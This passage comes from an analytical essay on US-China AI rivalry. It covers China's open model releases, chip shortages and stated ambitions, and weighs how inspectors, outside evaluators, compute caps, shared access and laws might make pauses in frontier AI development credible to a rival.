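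Some Americans take it more or less at face value. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", argued in 2025 that China was concentrating on putting existing AI to use while Silicon Valley was fixated on building AI that surpasses people. The published models support this view. Anyone can confirm a release by downloading the model, and the company can't take back the copies. In both respects open release is a better signal than any of the American pauses. But a company that publishes every model this year can still keep next year's to itself.

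There is also good evidence that scarce compute explains much of the policy. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Even Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has a small fraction of the capacity of the biggest American one. A company that can't serve millions of customers from its own computers has less to lose by letting customers run its models on theirs. It also has good reason to make its models cheap to run, and Castillo and Chan note that Chinese models often cost less to use than advanced American ones.

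Americans who suspect that China is waiting can point to its stated ambitions. A 2017 government plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. Amodei and Trump both treat China as a competitor for the lead, whatever China says about adoption. But these ambitions are public, so if China is biding its time in AI, it is doing so quite openly.

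The shortage of chips is the simplest explanation for now, but it doesn't rule out the others. China's delay in acquiring aircraft carriers is ambiguous in the same way. Americans would learn more if Chinese companies had all the chips they wanted. If those companies kept publishing their best models, it would be hard to attribute their openness to scarcity. If they stopped, they might have been biding their time, or they might only have found a way to make money, as American companies did when they kept their models closed. The chip controls prevent this test, at least until China can make enough good chips itself.

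### Ways to make restraint credible

Inspectors could visit data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, have drafted an international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to the draft because the parties do not trust each other.

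Inspectors can count chips fairly easily, but it is harder to find out what the chips are doing. To confirm Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, they would have to distinguish pretraining from the experiments and customer requests that run on the same kind of computer. That would mean examining the company's software, which contains its most valuable secrets. They could also miss a small site, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less computing than outsiders had assumed.

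Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see things that visitors to a data centre would miss, such as whether researchers are keeping to a 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company, and the White House has recommended similar steps to the industry. But a foreign government has to trust the evaluators too, and China has little reason to rely on a Californian nonprofit that Anthropic invited in. Anthropic would hardly give employee-like access to people the Chinese government had chosen, especially during a delay partly meant to protect its model weights from theft. Each side might accept evaluators from a neutral country, but they would need enough skill to detect cheating.

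A leader gives up less by holding back if its rivals must slow down too. OpenAI makes this its main argument for shared rules, saying they would keep careful companies from falling behind. But the same limit can affect two countries very differently. A cap on compute favours whoever has the better algorithms, while a common speed limit preserves the existing lead. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, and dislikes Amodei's idea of blocking models that become more capable without becoming safer. A compute cap seems easier for a foreign government to check, because the government can count chips but would have to take someone else's word that a model was safe.

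A leader could also share access to its AI, so that other countries would lose less by being behind. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current, safe AI applications while the agreement halted more dangerous work. But a leader can cut off access in a crisis, just when its rival most needs it, and China has learned from its experience with chips not to depend on American suppliers. Publishing the weights would prevent a cutoff, but nobody could recall the model afterward, and a model powerful enough to reassure a rival might also be powerful enough to help criminals attack computer networks.

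### A company's promise and a state's

A company can promise only what it will do itself. If Anthropic stops, OpenAI or Google can take the lead, and China will still face an equally strong American industry. Anthropic's delay could therefore be sincere and still do almost nothing to reassure China.

Courts can hold a company to its word, which gives it one advantage over a state. Amodei's proposed legislation would turn voluntary steps into legal duties, including risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could require American companies to slow frontier development with essentially no further preparation.

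To a foreign government, though, such a law is only as reliable as the state behind it. If Washington believed China was about to overtake the United States, it could repeal the law or order companies to speed up. A new president could also abandon an agreement the last one signed. China's government can give its companies orders more easily than Washington can, but it can also withdraw them more easily and with less public warning. Repealing an American law would take a vote in Congress, so China would probably know in advance, whereas Anthropic can end its delay without telling anyone.
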